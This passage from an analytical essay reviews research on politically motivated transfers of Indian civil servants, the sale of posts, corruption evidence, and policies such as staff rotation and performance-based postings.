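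This is the study's best evidence that control is the motive, but Iyer and Mani's theory did not predict the direction of the relationship. A loyal legislator and a loyal District Officer might instead have needed each other, for instance if the legislator picks the site for a road and the officer has to approve it. A new Chief Minister would then have concentrated transfers in districts where the party had already won, and that result would have fit the theory too. The theory rules out only the absence of any relationship, which is what the innocent explanations predict.

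Iyer and Mani also rely partly on the last column. They argue that a new boss would bring in a preferred team even when the party stays the same, but District Officers show no significant increase in transfers in that case. The estimated increase is 4.9 points, which is larger than the 3.7 they found for officers generally under a new Chief Minister of the same party, but it is too imprecise to be significant. The figures in the last column are also consistent with a difference of almost 20 points in either direction between districts with allied legislators and districts without. Most of the evidence against the innocent explanations therefore comes from changes of party.

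Control does not imply corruption either. A Chief Minister who has just won an election on a promise to build schools may replace a District Officer in hostile territory to get the schools built, or to direct the contracts to friends. The transfer would look the same in these data in both cases.

### Effects on districts

Iyer and Mani compared districts within the same state to see whether political transfers harm the public. They counted a transfer as political if it coincided with a change of Chief Minister. They found no significant difference in the share of children fully immunised in 2001, or in whether road projects approved in 2000 and 2003 were complete by June 2007.

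Poverty fell more slowly where political transfers were more common. Between 1987 and 1999, the poverty rate fell by 13 percentage points in the average district. Where the yearly chance of a political transfer was 10 percentage points higher, it fell by 0.9 points less. This result is only marginally significant. Other transfers were also associated with a slower fall in poverty, but the estimate is about a third as large, so part of the effect may come from frequent moves of any kind. Poverty could also lead to transfers, or some third factor, such as chronic local conflict, could lead to both. Iyer and Mani call the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive", which seems right.

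The null results for immunisation and roads do not show that political transfers are harmless, because District Officers are responsible for much else. Chief Ministers also choose where to make these transfers, so the districts that get them already differ from the rest. If a Chief Minister uses a loyal officer in one district and loyal legislators in another to achieve the same goal, the two districts may have similar services despite very different transfer rates.

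### How many transfers this explains

New Chief Ministers account for only about 3% of transfers in India. A state gets a new Chief Minister in 32% of years, and the chance of a transfer rises by 5.1 percentage points in those years. Averaged over all years, the increase is 1.6 points, compared with an overall 53% chance of a transfer.

Politics may have influenced some of the other 97% too, but many have ordinary causes. In a draft paper, *Bartering Bureaucrats* (2022), Helms, Pandya and Sekhri counted moves by district-level officers between 1995 and 2009 and found that about a third were promotions. Vacancies may add to the total, since a government short of officers has to keep shifting the ones it has. Deccan Herald's *How vacancies and relentless reshuffles are weakening India's administrative backbone* reports about 1,300 empty IAS posts, nearly a fifth of the authorised number.

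Transfers can also be frequent without a change of Chief Minister. Bhajan Lal Sharma was Chief Minister of Rajasthan throughout 2025. Lokmat Times (2025) reports that his government issued more than 70 transfer lists between January and mid-December, about one every five days, and moved over 1,100 officers of the IAS, the police and the state's own service.

The 3% therefore measures only one trigger for transfers, not political influence as a whole. A Chief Minister in the third year of a term can still transfer a District Officer as punishment, and Iyer and Mani's method would treat that as part of the normal rate of transfers. New Chief Ministers can also change who gets which post without changing the number of moves, for example by sending a loyalist to the finance department in a reshuffle that would have happened anyway. The caste result reflects this kind of choice.

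### Evidence that does not depend on a new Chief Minister

Changes of Chief Minister are not random. Iyer and Mani controlled for some of the factors that might both bring down a government and lead to transfers of officials, but nobody can measure all of them. A stronger design would use political changes that happen more or less by chance.

Kim and Lee (2022), in *Crime, Politics and Policing*, come close to showing that politicians transfer officials to control them. They studied state constituencies where a politician facing a serious criminal charge barely won or barely lost. Because these elections were so close, the places where the accused politicians won should be much like those where they lost, so later differences are probably due to the result. Senior police officers served for shorter periods in the districts where the accused politicians had won. Kim and Lee attribute this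 to politicians who benefit from a weak police force that they can manipulate. Their evidence concerns the police, not the IAS, but state governments can transfer but not sack officers in either service.

Helms and colleagues studied what happens when control of a post becomes more valuable. In late 2005 and early 2006, India removed the remaining barriers to foreign ownership in 110 industries. New foreign investment went mostly to six areas that had attracted it before: Delhi and its surroundings, and the states of Maharashtra, Karnataka, Tamil Nadu, Andhra Pradesh and Gujarat. Foreign companies need land, power and permits, so the officials who arrange these became more useful to politicians who wanted growth and to those who wanted bribes.

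A politician who wanted growth should have sent the most competent officers to these areas, while one who wanted bribes should have sent the most dependent. Helms and colleagues treat officers promoted from the state services as the dependent ones, because the Chief Minister nominates them for promotion and few have time to reach the top central posts. They enter the IAS at 43 on average, compared with 26 for examination recruits, and retire at 60.

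After 2005, the yearly chance of a move rose by 23.7 percentage points more for district-level officers in the six areas than for those elsewhere. There was no sign of this gap before 2006, and the gap lasted until the data end in 2009. State-service officers accounted for the increase, which was concentrated in the more corrupt states. Officers with better degrees or examination ranks moved no more than before.

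If this is right, transfers respond to what a post is worth to politicians even when the Chief Minister stays the same, and the 3% figure misses a good deal of political activity. But 23.7 points is suspiciously large, almost five times the effect of a new Chief Minister. The estimate compares six areas with the rest of the country, so it also includes anything else that changed in those areas around 2006, such as other effects of rapid growth. Calling the promoted officers loyal is also an assumption about the group, and many of them may be independent.

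### Newer records

Iyer and Mani's data end in 2004, but a 2024 study, *Meritocracy vs. Bureaucratic Patronage*, apparently has more recent figures. Citing that study in a newspaper article, *Governance Shuffle*, Mehta (2025) reports that key district-level officers stay in a post for an average of 1.3 years in Uttar Pradesh and 2.7 years in Kerala, where reshuffles after elections are also relatively contained. According to Mehta, the study associates short postings with delayed projects and weaker public services.

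Mehta does not say who wrote the study, which years it covers or what method it used, so it is weak evidence. If its figures are correct, states under the same national rules can differ by a factor of two. Kerala is also better off than Uttar Pradesh in many other ways, so the figures do not show that short postings cause bad services.

In *The Indian Administrative Service Meets Big Data*, a survey of the quantitative research, Vaishnav and Khosla (2016) conclude that political loyalty offers officers an alternative path to career success. This conclusion closely matches Iyer and Mani's finding and is probably based on it, so it should not count as a second confirmation. Vaishnav and Khosla also warn that some of the research they review was unpublished and its findings tentative.

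Researchers could directly replicate Iyer and Mani's calculations with the Trivedi Centre for Political Data's *Bureaucrats of India*, a dataset of IAS officers' postings from 1951 to 2020. It would add 16 years of changes in government, including several after the minimum tenure rule took effect in 2014.

### What a transfer record leaves out

Tamil Nadu had an unusually clear case in 2026, because the incoming Chief Minister had already said whom he wanted moved. In March, weeks before the state election, C. Joseph Vijay formally asked for the people in 11 senior posts to be transferred, accusing the government then in power of using the bureaucracy and police for political gain. He took office on 10 May. By 15 June his government had issued orders affecting 97 IAS officers and 96 police officers, according to South First's *Political vengeance or routine?* (2026), and nearly everyone on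 his list had moved.

The finance secretary went to run a state industrial investment corporation, and South First judged that many of the officers on the list moved to posts that seem considerably less powerful. But the commissioner of Chennai's city government went to commercial taxes, a department that officers prize, and the city's police commissioner became head of the anti-corruption directorate, one of the most powerful jobs in the state. The Election Commission had also removed several of the officers before the vote, including the Chief Secretary, so Vijay was not responsible for every move.

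G. Balachandran, a retired IAS officer, told South First that he saw the transfers as "a routine exercise meant to establish administrative control", not as a punishment. He added that they also reminded officers of who decides on postings. Iyer and Mani tried to distinguish routine reshuffles from political control, but Balachandran described these transfers as both.

If he is right, the orders were meant mainly as a message to the officers who stayed where they were. Career records give only posts and dates, so they can support the part of Iyer and Mani's argument about how politicians choose between officials, but they cannot show how often officials give way to keep their posts. If a Tamil Nadu officer saw what happened to the finance secretary and then approved something he would otherwise have refused, the data would show only that he was not transferred in 2026.

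## What do politicians gain from controlling postings?

A Chief Minister who replaces a District Officer may only want schools built where the party promised them. Control over postings can also bring in money. A politician can sell a post to an official who wants it, or make its current holder do favours for people who then pay the politician. Neither side puts such a deal in writing, so direct evidence of the payments is rare. The fullest account comes from fieldwork on the canals of South India in the 1970s. Later researchers have mostly inferred payments from transfer records and from the growth of officials' and politicians' wealth.

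### The sale of canal posts

In 1982 Robert Wade, a development specialist, published an account of how irrigation engineers in a South Indian state illegally raised large sums and passed part of the money to superior officers and politicians. He did not name the state, but he later wrote in *How to Make 'Street Level' Bureaucracies Work Better* that he did his fieldwork in Andhra Pradesh between 1975 and 1982.

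The state's irrigation department had about 40,000 employees, who built and ran the canals. Engineers divided the water among the larger units of a canal, and patrollers under them opened and shut the gates. Farmers often paid much less for water than it was worth to them, which left room for bribes. Senior officials could not easily check what happened on a distant canal, because information reached them through a long chain of subordinates, each of whom partly controlled what the next level up knew.

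An engineer could therefore make money from farmers by cutting off their water or threatening to. Sometimes a rumour of a shortage was enough. Farmers were likely to take an official warning that water would be short in the second growing season as a signal to start offering bribes.

The other source of money was construction and maintenance work. A government committee on corruption, quoted by Wade, reported in 1964 that public works contractors usually paid officials 7% to 11% of a contract's value and had trouble getting their bills paid if they did not. Pant's 1979 study of the Kosi canal system in Bihar, in northern India, reported much larger payments. Contractors there normally gave about 40% of the bill to officials and office staff and kept 10% to 20% as profit, which left 40% to 50% for the work.

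Engineers could not keep all of this, because they depended on politicians for their posts. The money moved roughly as follows:

| Who paid | Who received | What the payment bought |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Canal engineers | Water, or a promise not to cut it off |
| Contractors | Canal engineers | Contracts and prompt payment of bills |
| Canal engineers | Senior engineers and politicians | A lucrative post |
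| Ministers | The Chief Minister | The ministry they wanted |
| Politicians | Voters | Votes |

Wade is more tentative about the fourth row than the others, and writes only that ministers "may have to pay" for their ministries.

Politicians needed the money because elections were expensive. In the area Wade studied, people said a candidate needed at least 100,000 rupees to make standing for the state assembly worth considering, except perhaps in seats reserved for Scheduled Castes. In 1981, a serious candidate for village head in an average-sized village could expect to spend 30,000 to 50,000 rupees on a contested election. Candidates commonly bought votes, especially from poorer castes. Politicians also needed favours for their supporters, which only officials could provide.

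Wade called the transfer "the politicians' basic weapon of control" over officials. Politicians could sell a post, and they could remove an engineer who was too slow to pay or who refused favours to the contractors who supported them. An honest engineer therefore deprived a minister of both the payment for the post and the chance to use it to help a contractor.

Some of the money returned to the public when politicians spent it on votes. Levies on farmers and a share of the public works budget paid for benefits to voters, much as taxes do, but nobody could inspect the accounts or spend the proceeds on a public programme.

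### What a post cost

Officials paid politicians 40 times the average salary for a post overseeing irrigation, according to Wade's 1985 article on the market for public office, as cited in *Foreign Direct Investment Increases Bureaucratic Corruption* (Helms, Pandya and Sekhri, 2025). The 2025 paper does not specify whether the salary is monthly or annual, which makes a twelvefold difference.

Engineers who bought a post had little time to earn the money back. Wade's *Trust as a Factor in Canal Performance* reports that canal officers typically moved every 15 to 20 months, or sooner. If the price was 40 monthly salaries, an engineer who stayed 18 months had to collect more than two average monthly salaries in bribes each month to break even. If it was 40 annual salaries, the figure is about 27. On either reading, the buyer could not have afforded to run the canal honestly, though the price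 of one lucrative post does not show what ordinary posts cost.

Politicians who sell posts would not earn more by moving officials more often, because buyers would pay less for shorter postings. Suppose a post brings in 5,000 rupees a month more than the alternative. An engineer who expects to stay 18 months will pay up to 90,000 rupees for it, but only 45,000 if he expects to stay nine months. Halving the length of a posting doubles the number of sales but halves the price, so the politician earns the same amount.

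A minister who has just taken office can collect money for posts only by selling them again, because the previous minister has already collected it from the engineers who now hold them. If posts are for sale, this would lead to many transfers after a change of government even if no politician cared about officials' loyalty. Iyer and Mani's finding that transfers rise in the first months under a new Chief Minister fits this explanation as well as it fits their own. Their evidence on caste and on local legislators is harder to explain by sales alone, because a minister who cared only about the price would sell to anyone.

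### What the sales did to the canals

Wade thought canal engineers had an interest in keeping farmers unsure of getting water, because the engineers earned more that way. He saw this as evidence against some economists' argument that bribes can help an economy by making officials' behaviour more predictable. Engineers could also make plenty of money without running the canals well. Wade expected them to oppose any reform that weakened their control over water, and reported that the irrigation department in one southern state fought hard against a new agency set up to improve how canals were run.

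Wade, drawing on work by Henry Hart, also describes how uncertainty reinforces itself. Farmers who do not trust officials to deliver water on time take it out of turn, break the gates or pay bribes. This leaves less water for farmers further down the canal, who then do the same. Officials see little point in working conscientiously if farmers will break the rules anyway.

Some of the effects were good. Villages at the far end of a canal usually get the least water, and some of them paid engineers to patrol the upstream gates more closely and send more down. Water is worth more at the dry end, so this could be fairer and more efficient, particularly where the upstream villages lost no crops. Wade saw cases of this but had the strong impression that they were too few to make up for the damage. He also thought it would be a mistake just to stop the bribes and enforce the official plan for which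 crops farmers could grow where, because the plan often made no ecological sense.

Wade warned that merely excluding politicians from irrigation would in many cases expose farmers to worse extortion by engineers. Politicians took a share of the bribes, but some of the farmers were their voters, and an engineer answerable to nobody outside the department would have had even less reason to hold back. Wade wanted cheaper elections, proper training in canal management, and more reservoirs along the canals, filled on a published schedule so that farmers depended less on engineers' daily decisions.

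Wade's account is still the most direct evidence on the sale of posts, because it describes who paid whom and what for. But it comes mainly from one department in one state, and it is half a century old. Such payments are not documented, and people who talk about what a post costs may repeat gossip or exaggerate. An inquiry in another southern state did find a similar trade in irrigation posts, and Pant wrote that postings to places of choice on the Kosi canals involved "transactions of huge amounts of money". Wade also believed that departments with a cleaner reputation, such as agriculture and labour welfare, worked in much the same way, but he did not set out his evidence.

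### What an important post is worth to an IAS officer

Nobody would pay for a post that brought in only the salary. Researchers can check whether some IAS posts bring in more, because officers have to declare the land and buildings they own. In *Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments*, Chaudhary and Yuan (2021) digitised more than 31,000 of these declarations, covering over 5,100 officers between 2012 and 2020, and matched them to the officers' careers.

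They compared how officers' property changed after a move to an important ministry with how it changed over the same years for officers who made no such move. They took the idea of an important ministry from Iyer and Mani. Because they followed the same officers over time, lasting differences in family wealth, ability or political connections cannot explain the result.

After officers moved to an important ministry, their property was worth 53% more than it would otherwise have been, and they owned 19% more properties. The value grew 10% a year faster. The gain came mainly from the ministries where people most often report paying bribes, which are finance, urban development, and district administration and land revenue. It was more than three times as large in the states where bribery is most common as in other states. Officers who moved to an unimportant ministry tended to own fewer properties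 afterwards.

Chaudhary and Yuan tested several innocent explanations for the result. Officers buying a first home after settling into a good job did not drive it, nor did promotions, pay rises or rising house prices in the new location explain it.

Corruption is therefore a likely explanation, though the study observed no bribes. An official in urban development may know where a city is about to expand and buy land there without taking money from anyone. An officer whose friends win an election may also get both a better post and better investment opportunities, and a method that removes only the effect of permanent connections would wrongly attribute the gains from those investments to the post. But the figures could understate the gain, because bribes kept in cash or in a relative's name would not appear in them.

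The study also found that after a move to one of the bribery-prone ministries, the number of properties owned by officers serving in their home state rose 2.7 times as much as it did for officers from elsewhere. Iyer and Mani found that officers serving in their home state were also the most exposed to a change of Chief Minister, so the people who gain most from good posts may also be the most likely to lose them.

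If anything, this evidence suggests that politicians did not take all of the gain in money, and it does not show that they took any of it. If officers had bid the price of a post up to what it would bring in, they would have had little left to spend on property. Perhaps politicians gave the posts to friends, or did not know what they were worth. They may also have preferred to leave officers with something to lose. An officer who got a post for nothing has good reason to be helpful for as long as it lasts, while one who paid its full value loses little by upsetting the minister later, unless the minister removes the officer before the money is earned back.

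### Land officials who want to stay near home

A politician can profit from an official who takes no money, as the study of local land offices in India by Agnihotri, Dasgupta and Kapur illustrates. It covers 509 tehsildars, the officials who head the land office in a tehsil, or sub-district, from 173 districts in 33 states and territories. That is about one in twelve of India's more than 6,000 tehsils.

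Tehsildars keep land records, issue certificates and handle land disputes. According to ThePrint, one of their most significant powers is over the conversion of farmland for housing, shops or industry. Farmland is relatively cheap, and its value can rise a lot once it can legally be built on. Developers therefore want conversions approved, and they pay politicians for help through campaign donations and other finance.

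Like IAS officers, tehsildars have some legal protection against dismissal but not against transfer. Most want to work near their home town, in a place with urban amenities, and would give up part of their income to do so. The researchers argue that the threat of losing such a post makes even honest officials bend the rules for builders.

Suppose a plot is worth 10 million rupees as farmland and 50 million as building land. The developer could pay a politician 5 million to get the conversion approved and still be 35 million better off. The tehsildar who signs is only allowed to keep living at home, which costs the politician nothing because somebody has to fill the post anyway. The developer pays the politician directly, whereas the canal engineer collected the bribe and passed some of it up. An investigator who checked the tehsildar's bank account would therefore find nothing wrong.

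The sums could be very large. The researchers estimate from satellite data that about 19,452 square kilometres of rural land became built-up every year between 2015 and 2020. That seems high, since it would mean India built over roughly 3% of its area in five years. But even a fraction of that would give developers strong reason to want a cooperative land office.

It is less clear how strong the evidence is for the threats themselves. ThePrint does not report how much income tehsildars would give up, how many had received a threat, or how many conversions followed one. The threat can only work if tehsildars have something to lose, and their strong preference for living near home shows that they do, but not how often politicians make the threat or how often tehsildars give in. The researchers include payments from developers to politicians in their explanation, but nothing in ThePrint's report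 suggests that they observed any.

### Foreign investment and who gets the posts

In a 2022 draft, Helms, Pandya and Sekhri found a large rise in transfers in the six areas that received most of the new foreign investment after India relaxed its ownership rules in 2005. The 2025 version adds evidence on who got the best posts and whether politicians became richer.

Foreign companies often lack the local contacts that help Indian companies avoid paying bribes, and delays can cost them a lot. Across developing countries, they pay more than domestic companies to get routine administrative tasks done. The payments are usually small, and the American law against bribing foreign officials exempts payments for "routine governmental action".

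Helms and colleagues again compare the six areas with the rest of the country, allowing for each district's existing trend. Within the six areas, they then compare officers promoted from the state services with officers recruited by examination. The promoted officers became 17 percentage points more likely to be transferred than the others.

Governments are unlikely to have transferred these officers more often to protect investors from them, because promoted officers also became more likely to be appointed District Officer, which the researchers consider the most lucrative job in a district for an official who takes bribes. The extra transfers were concentrated in districts that had been more corrupt before 2005 and in those whose investment came from relatively corrupt countries.

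The argument still depends on promoted officers being easier to corrupt, and the evidence for that is mixed. Helms and colleagues cite earlier research in which IAS officers rated fellow officers with limited career prospects as less effective and more open to political interference. They also note that commentators often estimate that 25% of IAS officers are corrupt, and call this consistent with promoted officers making up a third of the service. But the similar percentages do not show that the corrupt officers are the promoted ones.

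A more innocent explanation is that governments choose promoted officers to help foreign companies settle in, because these officers have worked in the state for many years and know its land records and its other officials. Helms and colleagues reply that transfers did not increase for officers who were more competent or had stronger local ties. That is some evidence against this explanation, but long service in the state administration is itself a kind of local tie, and every promoted officer has it.

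### Did the politicians get richer?

To see whether politicians profited, Helms and colleagues compared state legislators who had narrowly won their seats with the runners-up they had beaten. A legislator in a booming district might get rich simply because land there became more valuable, but the runner-up lived through the same boom. The two also had almost equal support, so the main difference between them was that one held office.

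After 2005, winners' assets in the six areas grew 24% faster than those of runners-up, but only when the winner belonged to the state's governing coalition, which has influence over transfers, and a large share of the district's IAS officers had been promoted into the service. Most of the difference was in liquid assets, such as cash, which are more likely than land to reflect recent bribes.

The conditions matter more than the 24%. If holding office were enough to make someone rich, opposition winners should have gained too. If belonging to the governing side were enough, for instance because it brings government contracts, the type of official in the district should not have mattered. The result is consistent with legislators making money through officials they could get transferred. This evidence is indirect, because districts with many promoted officers may differ in other ways that make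 it easier for a governing-party legislator to profit. Results that appear only in particular subgroups are also more likely to be due to chance.

The study's most direct evidence of bribery comes from a World Bank survey of companies. After 2005, companies with majority foreign ownership became more likely to report being asked for an informal payment. That likelihood did not change for Indian companies or those with minority foreign ownership. This makes it less likely that corruption was rising everywhere. It also partly answers the objection that much else changed in the six areas around 2006, since most such changes should have affected Indian companies too.

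Foreign companies reported more demands and some legislators became unusually rich, but nobody in this study observed an official handing money to a politician. Wade described such payments on the canals. For the IAS, they remain an inference, though a fairly strong one.

### Why a Chief Minister would let legislators choose

Legislators cannot order transfers themselves, but Helms and colleagues argue that Chief Ministers order them at the direction of legislators from the governing coalition. Many coalitions are fragile, and a Chief Minister who lets a legislator choose the local officials keeps that legislator's support in return. On this account, the legislator profits from the officials, while the Chief Minister benefits by staying in office and need not receive any money.

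The researchers describe their evidence for this arrangement as largely anecdotal, and the arrangement does not fit well with one of Iyer and Mani's results. If allied legislators choose the officials in their districts, a new Chief Minister should replace more District Officers where allies hold the seats. But Iyer and Mani found the most replacements where the Chief Minister had no allies.

Both could be true. Iyer and Mani looked at the year a new Chief Minister takes over, whereas legislators may ask for favours throughout a term. Their data also end in 2004, before the boom in foreign investment made some districts much more valuable. A Chief Minister may install loyal officers in hostile districts to control them, and leave friendly districts to legislators who already have an officer they like.

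If legislators do trade their support for postings, a Chief Minister who gives up the power to transfer officials could lose the government. That is a reason to keep the power, even for a Chief Minister with no interest in bribes or in where schools are built.

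## When does moving officials serve the public?

Governments also have good reasons to move officials. Officials may be harder to corrupt if they work far from relatives and old friends, or leave before they form close local ties. A desirable posting can reward good work at little cost to the treasury. Voters who choose a new government presumably expect officials to carry out its programme, which may require putting different people in charge.

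### Are officials from elsewhere harder to capture?

Rulers have long kept officials away from home, as Xu, Bertrand and Burgess recount in *Organization of the State* (2021). Imperial China had a "rule of avoidance" that barred district magistrates from serving where they came from, and French kings had a similar rule for the royal officers who built France into an early nation state. Rulers feared capture, in which an official serves a private or local interest instead of the public one. But local officials speak the language, know whom to believe and may care more about the place.

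The IAS is a good place to test this because some officers serve in their home state and others do not. A direct comparison would be misleading, since recruits with better examination results were more likely to get their home state. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by using a detail of the allocation rule. Recruits competed for a home posting only against people from the same state, broad caste category and entry year. A recruit with no such rival was almost certain to go home if there was a vacancy. It was largely a matter of luck whether another candidate from the same state and category passed the examination that year. Being the only candidate raised the chance of a home posting by 23 percentage points, compared with a rate of 28% across all officers.

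In 2012 and 2013, 831 people who dealt with IAS officers rated 1,471 of them from 1 to 5 in confidential interviews. The raters were civil servants, state politicians and senior figures in business, the media and voluntary organisations. Xu and colleagues estimate that serving in their home state lowered officers' effectiveness ratings by 0.28 points, about half the gap between suspended officers and everyone else. The largest drop, 0.48 points, was in the rating for withstanding illegitimate political pressure. In a direct comparison, home officers and outsiders were rated almost equally effective, presumably because the home officers were more able to begin with.

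These ratings are opinions, and raters may repeat gossip. The pattern held when the researchers compared only ratings given by the same person, and when they allowed for whether the rater knew the officer directly. Suspensions are a more objective measure but much rarer. About 1.2% of officers were suspended in 2012, and those who had been the only candidate were 3 percentage points more likely to be suspended, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. Yearly records from 1980 to 2019 showed no difference on average, but did show one in the more corrupt states. Suspensions can also be political, and officers with local connections may be more exposed to that, so the ratings are the better evidence.

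The size of the effect varies widely between states. In a state with average corruption, officers who had been the only candidate scored about 0.11 standard deviations lower on an index of all five ratings. The gap was about 0.25 in a state one standard deviation more corrupt, and it disappeared or reversed slightly in a state one standard deviation less corrupt. The harm was greatest in Bihar, Rajasthan and Karnataka, and there was none in Kerala, Punjab or Uttar Pradesh. The result for Uttar Pradesh is surprising because Iyer and Mani found that Chief Ministers there favoured officers from their supporters' castes, but the estimates for single states are imprecise.

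Home officers also did worse in years when more of their fellow recruits came from the same state, though again only in the more corrupt states. This would make sense if corrupt officials need colleagues they can trust.

The 2018 version of the study suggests that Chief Ministers did some of the capturing. Xu and colleagues traced the birthplaces of 132 Chief Ministers who served between 1980 and 2010. In the months after a new Chief Minister took over, senior home officers were more likely to be moved and more likely to be promoted, especially if they came from the Chief Minister's own home district. Late in their careers, home officers were more likely than outsiders to be promoted even though people rated them as more corrupt. A Chief Minister may simply know and trust people from the same district. But distance may also protect officials partly because it separates them from the Chief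 Minister, as well as from local landowners and businesses.

This is a good case for posting officials away from home, but not for moving them often, because home officers and outsiders alike move from post to post within their state. The benefit also depends on someone other than the Chief Minister deciding who serves where, because Chief Ministers who could pick outsiders themselves could pick the ones who would be grateful to them.

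### Rotation and bribery in the laboratory

Even officials brought in from outside eventually make local friends. In June 1998 the German government issued a directive to rotate staff in posts where corruption was a particular risk, and the economist Klaus Abbink tested whether this would work. Field evidence is hard to get because nobody can measure bribery reliably before and after a reform, and governments tend to introduce rotation just after a scandal, when everyone is being careful anyway. Abbink therefore used a laboratory game in *Staff Rotation* (1999).

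In each round a "firm" could offer an "official" up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency. An official who accepted received three times what the firm had paid. The official then made either an honest or a corrupt decision. The honest one gave each player 36 talers. The corrupt one gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session.

Suppose the firm pays 4 talers and the official makes the corrupt decision. The firm ends up with 52 talers and the official with 42, both more than they would have earned by dealing honestly, while the others lose 48 in total. But an official who has already accepted the bribe could still decide honestly and end up with 48. If the two never expect to meet again, a selfish official will decide honestly, and a firm that foresees this will offer nothing. If they meet in every round, the official has a reason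 to keep the bargain, because otherwise the firm will stop paying.

Each game lasted 30 rounds, and in every round a pair who had exchanged a bribe had a 0.3% chance of being caught and losing all their earnings. Abbink had 54 people, mostly students at the University of Bonn, play with a new randomly chosen partner each round. He compared them with 18 pairs who had stayed together throughout an earlier experiment. The average offer was 1.65 talers among those who changed partners, 44% lower than the 2.93 talers among fixed pairs, and corrupt decisions were two-thirds less common. Firms that changed partners still offered a bribe in about a third of rounds.

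Later experiments suggest that rotation affects officials more reliably than it affects the people who bribe them. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries were less likely to reciprocate bribes when their partners changed, and that German firms also offered fewer and smaller bribes. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, officials had committed to reciprocating bribes. As many firms offered bribes with rotation as without it, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer corrupt decisions.

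Real rotation is much slower than in Abbink's experiment, where firms met a new official every time. A contractor in a district may deal with the same engineer dozens of times before the engineer leaves, and the experiment treated 30 meetings with the same partner as no rotation. Moving officials more often would bring an office closer to the experiment, but they would spend more of their time learning new jobs. Abbink points out that they would also need broader training and probably higher pay, so rotation is worthwhile only if it reduces bribery substantially.

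Some governments think the benefits of moving officials outweigh the drawbacks. U4, a research centre on corruption, describes how customs administrations rotate officials between offices at regular intervals. Estimates suggest that some developing countries lose 30% or more of their customs revenue to corruption.

A more important difference is that a computer picked partners at random in the laboratory, so nobody could sell officials a better partner or threaten to send them somewhere worse. On the canals of South India, engineers moved often and bribery was widespread, partly because they needed money to pay for their next post. Moving them may have weakened their ties with individual farmers and contractors, but it made them more dependent on the people who decided the moves.

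### The case for officials who stay where they are

Wade also studied canals in South Korea, where the rules for canal patrollers were almost the exact opposite of those in Andhra Pradesh. Wade sets them out as follows:

| | Andhra Pradesh | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Other work | Patrollers work full-time and can farm very little land | Patrollers must also be farmers |
| Selection | The local engineer chooses | Village headmen nominate, and the canal organisation approves |
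| Length of job | Permanent after a trial period | One year, then a new nomination |
| Rotation | A new post every six years | None |
| Home village | Patrollers may not serve in the area that includes it | Patrollers must live and farm in the area they serve |

The Indian rules were meant to separate patrollers from the farmers and tie them to the irrigation department. They do not seem to have worked, since Wade found that patrollers still identified much more closely with local people than with the engineers above them. The Korean rules relied on patrollers' local loyalties. Korean patrollers suffered like everyone else when a canal was badly run, and they had to satisfy the headmen of all the villages in their area each year to keep the job.

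The Korean organisations also watched patrollers closely. Each of the other employees was assigned one patroller, and once or twice a week rode out on a motorcycle, unannounced, to see whether the patroller was at work. They often stopped on the way to talk to farmers. This supervision was expensive, but it meant that everyone in the organisation heard directly about conditions on the canal. In Andhra Pradesh, such news had to be passed up the long chain of subordinates.

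The canal patrollers were relatively honest, although their many local friendships might have been expected to lead to bribery. Wade attributes this to frequent and often irregular inspections by national bodies, and to the general climate of an authoritarian state that felt threatened by North Korea. Neither is part of the patrollers' terms of employment, so the same terms might work less well elsewhere.

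Canal farming was far more productive in Korea than in India, but Wade says it is hard to know how much of the difference was due to how the canals were organised, because the countries also differed in climate, culture and the size of their canals. The comparison covers only two systems, and his Korean fieldwork dates from 1979. It supports no more than his view that the Korean contract was worth trying in India, though it does show that officials can provide good service while staying in one place among people they know, provided that somebody else is checking.

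Some evidence from within the IAS also favors officers with local roots. The political scientists Rikhil Bhavnani and Alexander Lee argued in 2018 that officers with local ties improve public services where citizens can hold them to account. According to Xu and colleagues, Bhavnani and Lee compared changes in districts' share of local officers with changes in the share of villages with a high school between 1991 and 2001. A high school is a more concrete result than a rating, but it is only one of officers' many responsibilities.

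The two studies appear to disagree about whether local officers are better, but they cover officers at mostly different stages of their careers. Bhavnani and Lee looked at district officers with less than 12 years of service, whereas everyone in the survey of ratings had served at least eight. In the more corrupt states, the gap in ratings between home officers and outsiders was widest among the most senior. A young officer building schools near home may therefore do better than an outsider, while a department head with 30 years of local friendships may do worse. If so, it would make sense to let officers serve near home early in their careers and send them away later. Neither study tested such a rule.

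### Postings as a reward for good work

Distance and rotation are ways of stopping officials from doing harm, but governments might also use postings to get them to work harder, as Khan and colleagues tried to do with the property tax department of Punjab, Pakistan. About a third of the department's inspectors changed areas each year, through a process the researchers describe as opaque and subject to political influence. An inspector who collected more tax had no particular reason to expect a better area.

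The researchers randomly divided the areas into groups of about ten, all within the same metropolitan area so that nobody would have to move house. A public computer draw then decided which groups would use a new rule. Inspectors in those groups learned at the start of the year that they would be ranked at the end by growth in either the tax they collected or the value they assessed. The best performer would get their first choice of area, the second would choose from what was left, and so on.

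With three inspectors and three areas, it might work like this:

| Inspector | Growth in tax collected | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Area received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asma | 20% | Market | Canal | Station | Market |
| Bilal | 12% | Market | Station | Canal | Station |
| Kamran | 5% | Station | Market | Canal | Canal |

Asma chooses first and takes Market. Bilal wanted Market too, but it is gone, so he takes Station, his second choice. Kamran is left with Canal, which he likes least. If Kamran had raised his growth to 13%, he would have overtaken Bilal and got Station, his favourite.

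None of the inspectors can gain by lying about which posting they want. If Bilal pretended to prefer Station, he would still get Station, but in a year when he came first he would miss out on Market. The department therefore learns which postings inspectors really want, which it needs to know if postings are to work as rewards.

The new rule raised revenue before anyone had moved. Inspectors under the rule collected about 5% more in the first year than those in the comparison groups, and inspectors who joined in the second year collected nearly 10% more. Revenue was rising everywhere, by about 12% in the first year and 31% in the second, so the rule made it grow 41% and 30% faster than it otherwise would have. The second-year gain was about three-quarters of the gain from the most successful bonus scheme the same researchers had tried in the department. The bonuses had almost doubled the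 wages of tax staff, while the new rule added nothing to the wage bill.

The extra money seems to have come mainly from enlarging the tax base, for example by adding properties that had escaped the tax. Inspectors who want a good ranking could also overcharge people, but an earlier study of bonuses by the same researchers found that inspectors raised revenue by correcting undertaxation, not by overtaxing.

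However, moving an inspector appears to reduce an area's revenue by about 6%, though this estimate is rough. A second consecutive year under the rule also clearly did not double its effect. Compared with inspectors who were never under the rule, those under it only in the first year collected about 11% more in the second year, those under it only in the second year collected about 8% more, and those under it in both years collected only about 4% more. The differences between these groups are imprecise.

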